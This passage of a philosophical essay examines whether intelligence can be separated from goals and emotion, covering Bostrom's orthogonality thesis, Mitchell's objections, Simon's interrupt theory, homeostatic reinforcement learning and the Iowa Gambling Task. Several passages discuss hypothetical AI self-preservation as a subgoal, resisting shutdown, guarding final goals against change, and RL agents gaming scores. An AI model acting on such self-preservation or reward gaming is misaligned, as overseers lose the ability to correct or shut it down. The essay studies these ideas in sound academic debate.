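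Armstrong's argument from oracles is harder to reject. He defines an oracle as a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone connected an oracle to a human-level AI with some goal G, the second AI could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best achieved G. Together they would form a superintelligent system with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that nobody could build an oracle, or that an oracle would lose its predictive ability when put to a different use. Mitchell could reply that an oracle able to predict human affairs would have acquired values along with its common sense, and might refuse to help. That is possible, but the refusal would come from the oracle's values rather than from a limit on its predictive ability.

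These arguments support conceptual separability better than design separability. Bostrom says in a footnote that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, which does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Armstrong assumes that human-level AI is possible and admits that he has not proved the thesis for agents people could build. For such agents, he claims only that high intelligence constrains final goals very little.

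### Having some goal and having a particular one

Bostrom's thesis concerns only the content of goals, and the dispute with Mitchell often goes wrong because people overlook this. A paperclip maximiser is disposed to produce paperclips, which is a kind of desire, and it also has operational autonomy. So a proof that intelligence requires desire would not refute the thesis. The thesis also doesn't support the idea of an intelligence that wants nothing, and AI designs meant to answer questions without pursuing goals raise a separate issue.

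Other traits on Mitchell's list may emerge because they help a machine achieve its goals. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that machines will have no self-preservation instinct or other destructive "emotions" unless engineers build them in. Russell replies that a machine will acquire them anyway as subgoals, because it is hard to achieve an objective after being switched off. A subgoal of staying switched on would have some of the same effects as fear, such as overriding other tasks when someone reaches for the plug, so it would be something like a functional emotion.

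Selfhood might survive only in a minimal form. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its final goal from change, since it will achieve less of what it now wants if it later wants something else. Software can copy itself and swap memories, so such an agent might care little about preserving any one copy, as long as its goal was carried forward. It would have much less of a narrative self than a person. It would also have little use for goal autonomy, because revising its final goal would normally count as a loss.

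Mitchell also claims that a machine's objectives would develop together with its common sense and social values, through its life among people, and this does conflict with the thesis. If she is right, nobody could take a finished general intelligence and insert a goal of their choice. The philosopher Leonard Dung writes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that to undermine the thesis, someone would have to show that a system needs specific final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. Mitchell's claim has roughly this form, but to complete it she would need to name an ability that a learner could not acquire with the wrong goals.

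Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. A toddler who works out that her playmate is crying because she took his truck may be learning about minds and fairness at once. Dung replies that the thesis that intelligence and goals vary independently does not separate intelligence from moral understanding. A machine might write excellent papers on ethics and have no interest in acting on them. This is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence *must* be moral, but Railton makes the weaker claim that moral abilities would tend to come with general intelligence by default. Dung agrees that this weaker claim is consistent with the letter of the thesis.

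Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers choose the reward, and much the same methods work for almost any choice. Some programs have learned to score points indefinitely in video games by moving in circles, which takes skill but achieves nothing the designers wanted. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from just any reward. He also notes that the argument may not apply to systems that learn in other ways. Language models are a difficult case for his argument because they learn from a vast amount of human writing before engineers apply any reward, and Mitchell's claim is about what a mind picks up from people.

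### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the use that Bostrom and others make of the thesis. They reconstruct the argument for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
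3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A foot soldier needs the instrumental kind to carry out an order. A general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. People can also ask whether a war is worth winning.

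To show the difficulty, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories about AI risk, such a program realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. It never seems to consider that some things might be more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit on its thinking arbitrary. A program that can think about bribery and power supplies should also be able to think about its own goal, and if it can't, they doubt that it is general enough to be the danger described in the first premise.

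In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can, including that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would reject that thought as false. It might also reject "killing all humans has negative utility", which is false if utility means the number of Go games won.

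The same reasoning applies when a machine reflects on its final goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether to devote itself to preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promises a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

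Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if three contested views in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but gives the combination some probability. He also admits some circularity, since he assumed from the start that an agent could have a stable final goal. Dung thinks Häggström concedes too much. He argues that philosophers who tie moral judgement to motivation are describing what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine called killing wrong and went on killing, they would conclude that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but that conclusion would not stop it from killing.

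Häggström's reply works for an agent with one settled goal. People rarely have one, and he attributes our readiness to revise our aims to confusion about what we want. Mitchell might see this readiness as part of how general intelligence works. Someone torn between her career, her children and her religion has no single standard for ranking them, so thinking about them can change what she wants. If general intelligence grows out of such a mixture of aims, reflection could alter a machine's goals much more often than Häggström expects. But Müller and Cannon would still have to explain why reflection would make those goals better.

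### Replies to Mitchell

Most direct replies to Mitchell's 2021 paper have come from online forums. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* agrees that a paperclip maximiser able to threaten people would need a fairly accurate model of the world, but denies that it would have to adopt human values. In its example, a maximiser has learned only from simulated physics and controls only where clouds form. It might find that putting clouds in a thousand exact places triples paperclip production, a strategy no human would understand. The thought experiment separates prediction from values, but such a system would have a very odd sort of intelligence, and Mitchell limited her claim to machines that operate in the human world.

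A comment below the review contains a better argument for Mitchell's position. Since the training data for AI comes from people, it may be exceedingly hard to train a pure paperclip maximiser that has absorbed no other human values. This argument is about design, so it is easier to defend than Mitchell's and does not dispute Bostrom's claim about which minds are possible. It is also less reassuring, because human writing contains cruelty as well as kindness and, according to the review, AI systems trained on human data pick up human biases by default.

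The forum participant who argued that sociopaths have every trait on Mitchell's list had also written a report restating the case for AI risk without relying on "purely rational" machines. The participant found it plausible that advanced AI would have those traits too. Mitchell could answer that sociopaths lack particular emotions, such as guilt, and Railton's evidence suggests that this lack may impair other kinds of thinking. Even so, Mitchell lists only general kinds of trait, and a person can have all of them and still want terrible things. But the example of sociopaths doesn't show that a mind with all these traits could want something as alien as paperclips.

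The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose objection is close to Mitchell's, thinks a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell replies that the machine may fully understand those problems, but they are not its concern. He compares it to a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. The comparison is fair for a car, because a passenger chooses the destination, but Mitchell doubts that anyone could set a generally intelligent machine's goals in this way.

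### Intelligence as a set of abilities

Some researchers separate intelligence from the other traits simply by the way they measure it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI whose thinking has at least the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult's. They take their categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up by analysing which abilities go together in people's test results. Ten domains count for 10 points each, and 100 points would mean that a system has general intelligence. Their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, were:

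| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

No domain in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues measures emotion, desire or autonomy. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition also leaves out six physical or sensory domains from an earlier list of sixteen human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Supporters of embodied cognition reject this distinction.

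Parts of Mitchell's list are included as abilities. Common sense is worth 2 points, and GPT-4 already earned both on questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Mitchell uses the term much more broadly, to include seeing what is relevant in an unfamiliar situation. Reasoning about other people's mental states falls under on-the-spot reasoning. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes remembering specific events and their context, something a narrative self also needs.

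The definition doesn't show that intelligence can exist without the traits it omits. The theory behind it comes from tests of people, nearly all of whom have emotions, desires and a sense of self. These tests identify abilities from differences between people, so they could easily miss something every test-taker relies on. Similarly, a comparison of fast and slow sprinters would reveal differences in stride and muscle but might not reveal the need for oxygen, which all sprinters share. To learn whether a system can do without emotion, researchers would have to build one that scored 100 and then check whether emotion played a part in how it worked.

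How testers run the assessment also matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition excludes autonomous agency but does not state whether performing when prompted is enough. A system that could solve any problem it was given, but did nothing else, might get full marks. Whether it would count as generally intelligent depends on whether intelligence includes finding problems as well as solving them.

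Anil Seth separates intelligence from consciousness, tying only consciousness to life. If he is right, a lifeless machine could reach 100 points and still lack felt emotion and any experience of being a self, though it might have functional emotions.

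## The view that any general intelligence needs the functions of emotion

Several AI researchers expect any capable agent to have functional emotions, whether or not it feels anything. They argue that an agent with many goals, and with limited time, knowledge and computing power, needs mechanisms that do what emotions do in people, though these need not resemble the human ones. If the argument works, it fills a gap in Mitchell's. She reasons from how humans evolved, while these researchers reason from problems that every limited agent faces, so their argument would apply to machines too.

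### Simon's interrupt

The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon gave the argument its classic form in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that no computer program thought as people do. Neisser wrote that human thinking starts in close association with emotions and nearly always serves several motives at once. Simon agreed that the programs of the time lacked both features and tried to show how to add them.

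Simon assumed that the brain is basically a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time. People can attend to only a few items at once. He also argued that closely linked parts working in parallel need a serial coordinator. In his model, the processor runs a hierarchy of routines. "Walk to the 1400 block" calls up "walk the length of a block", which calls up "step with left foot". Every step serves the routine at the top, so the system pursues a single goal.

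If such a system has several needs, it must be able to stop working on one and turn to another. Simon listed four conditions for ending a routine:

- Achievement: it has reached its goal, such as finding a checkmate.
- Satisficing: it has found something good enough, such as a move that wins at least a pawn.
- Impatience: it has used up its time, and may settle for the best option so far.
- Discouragement: it has tried a set of methods and they have all failed.

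Other goals can wait in a queue. A single goal can also combine several criteria, as when a gentleman wants a dinner that is cooked, legally obtained and eaten with a knife and fork. Simon concluded that a system can serve many motives without any special mechanism for emotion. On his account, a system can have desires, in the thin sense of being disposed to pursue something, without having emotions.

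Emotion becomes necessary when some needs cannot wait. A woman doing her accounts under a tree should stop when she hears a branch crack. She needs some process that monitors for urgent events while she works and can interrupt her. Simon named three sources of interruption: sudden events outside, bodily needs such as hunger once they pass a threshold, and alarming associations in memory. He identified this interrupt system with much of what people call emotion.

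An interruption often also arouses the body. Simon assumed that emotional feelings come from this arousal, but he left feelings out of his theory. He thought the interruption caused the arousal, not the other way around. As evidence, he cited experiments in which animals still behaved emotionally after researchers had destroyed much of the connection between the brain and the nerves that control functions such as heart rate.

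The theory also explains why emotion fades with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled cyclist can talk and watch the road calmly. Social life is so emotional because other people are the least predictable part of most people's surroundings. Like Mitchell, Simon connects emotion with living among others, but his reason would apply equally to a machine that had to deal with people. He admits that the theory probably does not cover the intense emotion people may feel when listening to music.

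The argument assumes an environment in which delay is harmful. Simon himself wrote that a leisurely response is adequate in a "mild, benign environment". A program that looks for mathematical proofs, with no deadline and no body to protect, could work through its queue without interruption. Extra hardware also reduces the need for interruptions, since a company can run one copy of a program to watch for intruders and another to write code. But the copies will still compete if they share a scarce resource, such as a robot's only pair of arms.

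### Emotions that nobody designed

In *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), the philosopher Aaron Sloman and his colleague Monica Croucher developed Simon's idea into a prediction about machines. They argued that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. The real or imagined fulfilment or violation of one motive can disturb the processes that serve another. Understanding emotion therefore means studying how the whole mind is organised.

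Sloman (1990), in *Emotions*, a post to an online discussion group, argued that nobody would have to install emotions deliberately, because a limited agent with many changing motives in an unpredictable world needs mechanisms that can "incidentally" produce emotional states. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, examined how an agent handles its motives. In Sloman's theory, a filter protects attention from most motives, and a motive's "insistence" is its power to get through. The agent needs this filter, but the filter has to work quickly, so it makes mistakes. For example, a student may decide to forget about her former boyfriend until after an exam and still be uselessly distracted by thoughts of him on every page.

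Sloman distinguished having an emotion from feeling it, and thought that feeling it also requires mechanisms for self-monitoring. But self-monitoring can hardly be enough, since a program can log its own interruptions without, presumably, feeling them. The full range of human emotions, including nausea and being startled, would also require a body like ours or a simulation of one. Still, Sloman thought that a nearly disembodied intelligence could be excited about a mathematical discovery it expected to make and disappointed when it failed. He therefore accepts Mitchell's link between intelligence and emotion but rejects most of her case that intelligence needs a body.

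Samuel Adams and Steve Burbeck, two researchers at IBM, dispute Sloman's claim that emotion is a by-product of the system and not a component. The answer affects design separability, because engineers could remove a component and see what the system could no longer do. To remove a by-product, they would have to change the mechanisms that produce it, and the agent might then handle its motives less well. So emotion is harder to remove on Sloman's view, even though he assigns it a smaller function.

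### Choosing what to notice and what to want

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that the question was whether machines could be intelligent without emotions, not whether intelligent machines could have them. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006) he described each emotional state as a different way of thinking, which the brain produces by switching some of its resources on and others off. An angry person, for example, may act faster and more boldly but think less about the future. Like Simon's interrupt, Minsky's emotions change what an agent is working on, but they also change how it works. If Minsky is right, emotion is not a separate faculty that a designer could leave out.

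The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that reasoning needs emotion to get started. An agent knows too many facts to check each one for relevance, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem, and logic does not determine which facts to consider. Emotions make some facts stand out and some questions feel urgent. A jealous husband, for example, notices a second wine glass in the sink that he would otherwise have ignored, though he may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

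Something must direct attention before reasoning can begin, but it may not have to be an emotion. Chess programs use a learned estimate to decide which moves to examine, and language models calculate how much weight to give each earlier word. De Sousa could answer that both have a fixed task, and that an agent with many tasks also needs something to shift its whole pattern of attention when its situation changes. On this view, a state that did this would be a functional emotion.

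In *Emotional control*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2011) considers how such an agent chooses its current goal. Someone playing chess usually tries to win, but a father playing with his daughter may try to lose without letting her notice. Gros thinks emotions determine this choice. He links them to neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that spread through large areas of the brain and alter its general settings. With one setting an animal concentrates on its task, and with another it is curious and easily distracted.

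Gros argues that an agent in a complicated world needs a fast way to approximate which goal would best serve its long-term interests. It could calculate this in principle, but it will never have enough information, time or computing power to do so. He suggests that emotional control differs from other adjustments because it has a preferred level. For example, an angry person tries to become less angry, and finds it rewarding when this works.

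Scarcity shows that every agent needs shortcuts. Gros makes the further claim that these shortcuts must resemble moods, and supports it mainly by pointing out that the advanced intelligences we know of, all of them animals, work this way. He also limits his argument to systems whose task is to survive, and leaves open whether human-level AI could take another form. He finds it implausible that a hyper-intelligent robot would wait "emotionless in its corner" until its boss called. Language models are not hyper-intelligent, but they wait for a prompt, and their abilities are far broader than those of the specialised programs Gros had in mind.

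LeCun expects machines built to his proposed design to have the equivalent of emotions. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that uses a world model to predict the results of its actions and chooses those with the lowest cost. An "intrinsic cost" module, which its designers fix and learning cannot change, measures the agent's present discomfort. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. A robot might have a high intrinsic cost when its battery is low, and its critic might predict a high cost when it is far from a charger. LeCun compares intrinsic cost to pain and hunger. Expecting machines to have emotions is consistent with his doubts about a self-preservation instinct in them, since the designers would choose what causes discomfort.

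### Reward as the reduction of need

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) shows mathematically how a need could guide learning. Theories of reinforcement learning usually assume that an animal tries to maximise reward, without explaining what makes something rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin define an outcome's reward by its effect on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

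Each regulated quantity has a current value, hᵢ, and an ideal value or set point, hᵢ*. The drive, D, measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H stands for all the current values together, and the numbers n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance. If an outcome such as a meal changes the body's state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

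r = D(H) − D(H + K)

In a simplified case, the agent's only need is food and its drive is the square of the shortage (n = 2 and m = 1). Each meal supplies one unit:

| Units short before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same meal gives an agent that is three units short five times the reward it gives one that is one unit short, and it punishes an agent that is already full. The squared drive also makes the agent avoid risk. An agent three units short gets a reward of 5 from a guaranteed meal, but an even chance of two meals or none gives it 8 or 0, an average of 4.

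Keramati and Gutkin themselves require n to be greater than m and m greater than 1, which makes needs compete. With n = 4 and m = 2, the figures for a single need stay the same. But if the agent is also three units short of water, eating lowers its drive from √(3⁴ + 3⁴), or about 12.7, to √(2⁴ + 3⁴), or about 9.8. Thirst reduces the value of the meal from 5 to about 2.9. Real animals behave similarly. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

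Keramati and Gutkin also prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective, provided that the agent discounts future rewards, valuing them less than immediate ones. Suppose one agent goes from three units short to two and then to one, while another goes from three to five and then to one. The first gets rewards of 5 and 3, and the second gets −16 and 24. Both totals are 8, so without discounting, the more dangerous second route is just as good. If each agent multiplies its second reward by 0.9, the totals become 7.7 and 5.6, so the safer route is better.

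An agent can also learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive signal each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to counteract the expected drop. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response. Fear also prepares an animal for harm that has not yet happened.

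The theory has support from animal research, including work on dopamine and salt in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. It explains how a system with needs could rank them, and a drive that changes what is worth doing meets the definition of a functional emotion. But the theory does not show that a system must have needs to be intelligent. The video-game programs that Dung discusses learned from a score, which need not depend on any internal state.

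### Machines that can be damaged

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio want machines to have needs because this might make them more intelligent. Damasio is known for the hypothesis that bodily feelings, or somatic markers, guide human decisions. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), he and Man proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors. Such a robot would have to monitor its own condition and keep it within safe limits. Man and Damasio regard feelings in living creatures as mental expressions of how well the body is doing. They suggest that a machine regulating a vulnerable body could have something equivalent, which would give it motives and a way to evaluate its own behaviour.

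Man, Damasio and the computer scientist Hartmut Neven tested part of this idea in *Need is All You Need* (2022) by training neural networks to recognise pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. An error in an ordinary network affects only the training signal, but in these networks, the network's perceptions and classifications could also excite or inhibit its own artificial neurons, which changed how fast it learned. Recognising the pictures correctly therefore helped the network regulate its own ability to learn.

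The experimenters then changed which labels went with which pictures, so the networks had to unlearn old associations and learn new ones. The networks with needs adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. They also did better when the rate of change varied. Man and his colleagues conclude that vulnerability can help a learner adapt, but only under certain conditions.

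This is evidence that self-regulation can be useful, but the task was narrow, and vulnerability may not have caused the improvement. An engineer could write a rule that makes any network learn faster after a run of mistakes, without giving it anything like a need. The harm was also only a change in a program's settings. Nobody has shown that a robot with a fragile body reasons better across many domains than an equally well-trained robot with a tough one.

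### Whether an interrupt can be fear

One of Simon's examples suggests that calling an interrupt an emotion may add very little. EPAM, a program that simulated how people memorise nonsense syllables from a rotating drum, could detect the drum turning and stop work on one syllable to attend to the next. It had a rudimentary form of the mechanism that Simon identified with emotion, but few people would say that it was startled when the drum turned.

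In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues against naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. He suggested renaming a routine called UNDERSTAND as G0034 and seeing whether it still seemed to understand anything. Mitchell's 2021 paper includes such "wishful mnemonics" among the four fallacies it describes. If someone had called EPAM's interrupt "surprise", they could have renamed it G0034 without losing anything.

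An animal's fear would be much harder to rename, because it has so many effects at once. A frightened deer stops feeding, treats every rustle as a threat, gets ready to run and avoids the same clearing the following week. If a robot had a single state with most of these effects, "fear" would be a useful name for it, because someone who knew that the robot feared stairs could predict how it would behave on an escalator. Researchers have looked for something comparable in language models by studying emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts.

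How much we learn from calling a state an emotion therefore depends on how many of an emotion's functions it performs, which creates a difficulty for the view. If any interrupt counts as an emotion, every agent in a dangerous world plausibly needs emotions, but by that standard EPAM nearly had one. If an emotion has to do most of what fear does in a deer, the claim is far more interesting, but Simon's argument no longer supports it, because an engineer could build separate mechanisms for interrupting, remembering and avoiding, with no single state joining them. Minsky and Gros give some reason to expect broad states, since changing many settings at once is a quick way to respond to a new situation. This makes such states likely in capable agents, but not necessary.

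### Whether a set point makes anything matter

A thermostat has a set point, but nobody thinks it minds the cold. If its owner changes the setting from 20 degrees to 12, it maintains the new temperature just as reliably. Critics of homeostatic machines can make the same argument about a robot that seeks a charger whenever its battery falls below a level its designer chose. On this view, the robot desires to recharge only in the thin sense that it is disposed to do so, and being low on power matters to the designer rather than to the robot.

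People did not choose their own set points either. Evolution gave humans a body temperature of about 37 degrees, and Keramati and Gutkin treat an animal's set points as adjustable by evolution. Yet being cold matters to someone who has fallen into a frozen lake. So an outside origin is not enough to stop a set point from mattering.

An enactivist would look at what happens when a system strays from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin point out that an animal's temperature can never return to normal once it has risen above 45 degrees. But when one of their simulated agents drifts 61 units from its set point, a number gets larger and the computer keeps running. On the enactivist view, sense-making requires that a system's own continuation be at stake. Man and Damasio's soft robot is an attempt to meet this condition, because poor regulation would damage its own regulating machinery.

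Fragility and self-regulation still don't seem to be enough for anything to matter to a machine. A laptop that gets too hot slows its processor to prevent damage, but few people think that overheating matters to the laptop. An enactivist can explain this by saying that a laptop does not produce and maintain its own parts, though neither would Man and Damasio's robot. Someone who thinks things can matter only to a being that feels would say that both machines lack felt emotion, unless building the robot turned out to create it.

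Functionalists, who think that a mental state consists in what it does, have a different explanation. The laptop's response to heat has no effect on what the machine remembers or plans. A low battery, however, might affect everything a robot did, including what it noticed, which risks it took and which promises it made to its owner. A functionalist would then say that running low mattered to the robot, even if it felt nothing and a designer had chosen the threshold. Someone who thinks that nothing matters to a being without feelings would reply that the robot only had a more elaborate thermostat. Simon's argument doesn't depend on which answer is right, since an interrupt would save the robot from a falling branch in either case.

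## Human reasoning without emotion

If a mind with limited time needs something like emotion to decide what to attend to and when to stop, a person who has lost much of his emotion should think or decide badly. Neurologists have looked for this effect in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. The best-known patient, EVR, still did very well on intelligence tests but could no longer manage his own life, so both sides of the dispute over whether intelligence can be separated from emotion can cite him.

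### Patient EVR

Before his illness, EVR was happily married with two children and a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* Surgeons then removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes, which left damage on both sides. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that EVR, who had been a successful accountant, then drifted through several jobs, divorced twice in two years and went bankrupt in a risky venture with a disreputable partner. He could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant.

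Eslinger and Damasio published the case in 1985, when the changes had lasted eight years. They reported that EVR's "measurable" intelligence was superior, which had led people to think he was faking. Antonio Damasio made him famous as "Elliot" in *Descartes' Error* (1994). *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) lists the abilities that tests found intact, including working memory, attention, flexible thinking and even knowledge of how people should behave. EVR also remained active, unlike patients with auto-activation deficit, who stop thinking and acting unless someone prompts them.

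Further tests showed that EVR and similar patients had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings, and that their bodies reacted abnormally to emotional pictures but not to neutral ones. Damasio concluded that the loss of emotion caused the bad decisions. However, the same injury could have damaged two separate abilities, one for feeling and one for choosing. EVR also still had weak emotions, so his test scores can't show how well someone with none would reason.

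### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio proposed a mechanism to connect the two losses. A somatic marker is a bodily reaction, or the brain's simulation of one, that marks an option as good or bad. The mechanism has four steps:

1. A choice turns out well or badly, and the outcome sets off an emotional reaction in the body, such as a racing heart.
2. The brain associates this reaction with the choice.
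3. When the person considers a similar choice, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reactivates the reaction.
4. The reaction steers the person away from bad options, leaving fewer to reason about carefully.

Suppose a charming stranger offers a woman a business deal, and something in his manner reminds her of a partner who once cheated her. Her stomach tightens and she declines before working out the likely profits. Someone without markers would have to analyse every offer in full. Damasio thought that such a person would either deliberate endlessly or accept offers that others would dismiss at once. EVR deliberated at length over restaurants and accepted business offers that others would have turned down.

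The reaction in step 3 can take two routes. In the "body loop", the heart, gut or muscles actually change and the brain detects the change. In the "as-if loop", the brain only simulates the change it expects, which is faster. Damasio also allowed that markers could work without the person noticing them. According to the hypothesis, then, human decision-making needs functional emotion, but not necessarily felt emotion.

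### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa needed a test that EVR would fail. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, introduced a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. The experimenter explains that some decks are worse than others without saying which. The payoffs below combine the descriptions by Dunn and colleagues and by a 2025 review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*:

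| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 each | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $25 to $75 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Drawing 100 cards from decks A and B loses a player $2,500, while drawing them from C and D gains $2,500. In the 1994 experiment, 44 healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, but six patients with ventromedial damage preferred the bad ones throughout. EVR played several times and never learned. Bechara and colleagues called this "myopia for the future", because the patients seemed to choose the bigger immediate win and ignore later losses.

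The next experiment, reported in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), looked for the markers themselves by measuring skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, in seven patients and 12 healthy players. Both groups reacted after wins and losses. The healthy players also began to react before drawing a card, most strongly when the card came from a bad deck, but the patients never developed this anticipatory reaction.

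In the 1997 paper *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, the Iowa researchers tested whether this reaction came before conscious knowledge. They interrupted ten healthy players and six patients after the first 20 cards and then every ten cards to ask what they knew and how they felt about the game. The healthy players began to show anticipatory reactions and make better choices before they could voice even a hunch about the decks. About 30% of the healthy players never worked out the game but still played normally, while half the patients worked it out and kept choosing badly.

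This last result seems to support Mitchell's view of an integrated mind, because the patients had the right information but could not use it. The case for emotion also requires that the healthy players' bodily reactions guided their choices.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa researchers had missed much of what players knew, because players asked to say "all you know" about a game leave out guesses they consider too uncertain to mention. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a more detailed questionnaire at the same intervals. The students rated each deck, predicted its average result and estimated how often and how much it lost. Another 20 students answered the original questions, to check that the detailed questionnaire did not itself improve play. The two groups performed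 about equally well.

Maia and McClelland also judged each choice by what the player had experienced so far. The $100 decks are the better ones early in the game, so a player who prefers them then is not making a mistake. By this standard, most players knew a good strategy every time the researchers asked, and knew it more reliably than they followed it. Only two seemed to play well without any accurate figures in mind. One was choosing more or less at random, and the other could explain what was wrong with the bad decks.

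The finding means the players' choices can be explained without an unconscious guide, but it doesn't prove that there was none. Maia and McClelland point out that players may have had conscious knowledge without basing their choices on it. In a reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) noted that the new study neither tested patients nor measured skin conductance. They also argued that their central claim was that emotional signals assist thinking, whether or not the person is aware of them. Dunn and colleagues think this retreats from earlier statements and makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from other accounts of decision-making.

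The retreat matters less to the separability question than it did to the original debate, because a conscious bad feeling about deck B could be just as necessary for good choices as an unconscious one. The Iowa researchers need to show that a marker causes the choice, and that the player's sweat isn't merely a result of already knowing which deck is risky.

### Whether the body guides the choice

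Skin conductance may not indicate which decks are bad. In the original game, the bad decks also have the more variable payoffs. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who changed the payoffs so that they varied more in the good decks. Players still chose the good decks, but their anticipatory reactions were stronger before choosing from them. Damasio's group replied that a marker can be positive as well as negative. If so, the brain needs something besides skin conductance to distinguish the two, and Maia and McClelland note that the group had not identified it.

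Other evidence suggests that people can play well without this skin reaction. Dunn and colleagues describe a study that divided 96 students into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players' skin reacted differently to good and bad decks, although the moderate players had also learned the game. They also report that six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that prevents the nervous system from producing reactions such as sweating, played better than healthy people. Patients whose spinal cords had been severed at the neck played as well as healthy people.

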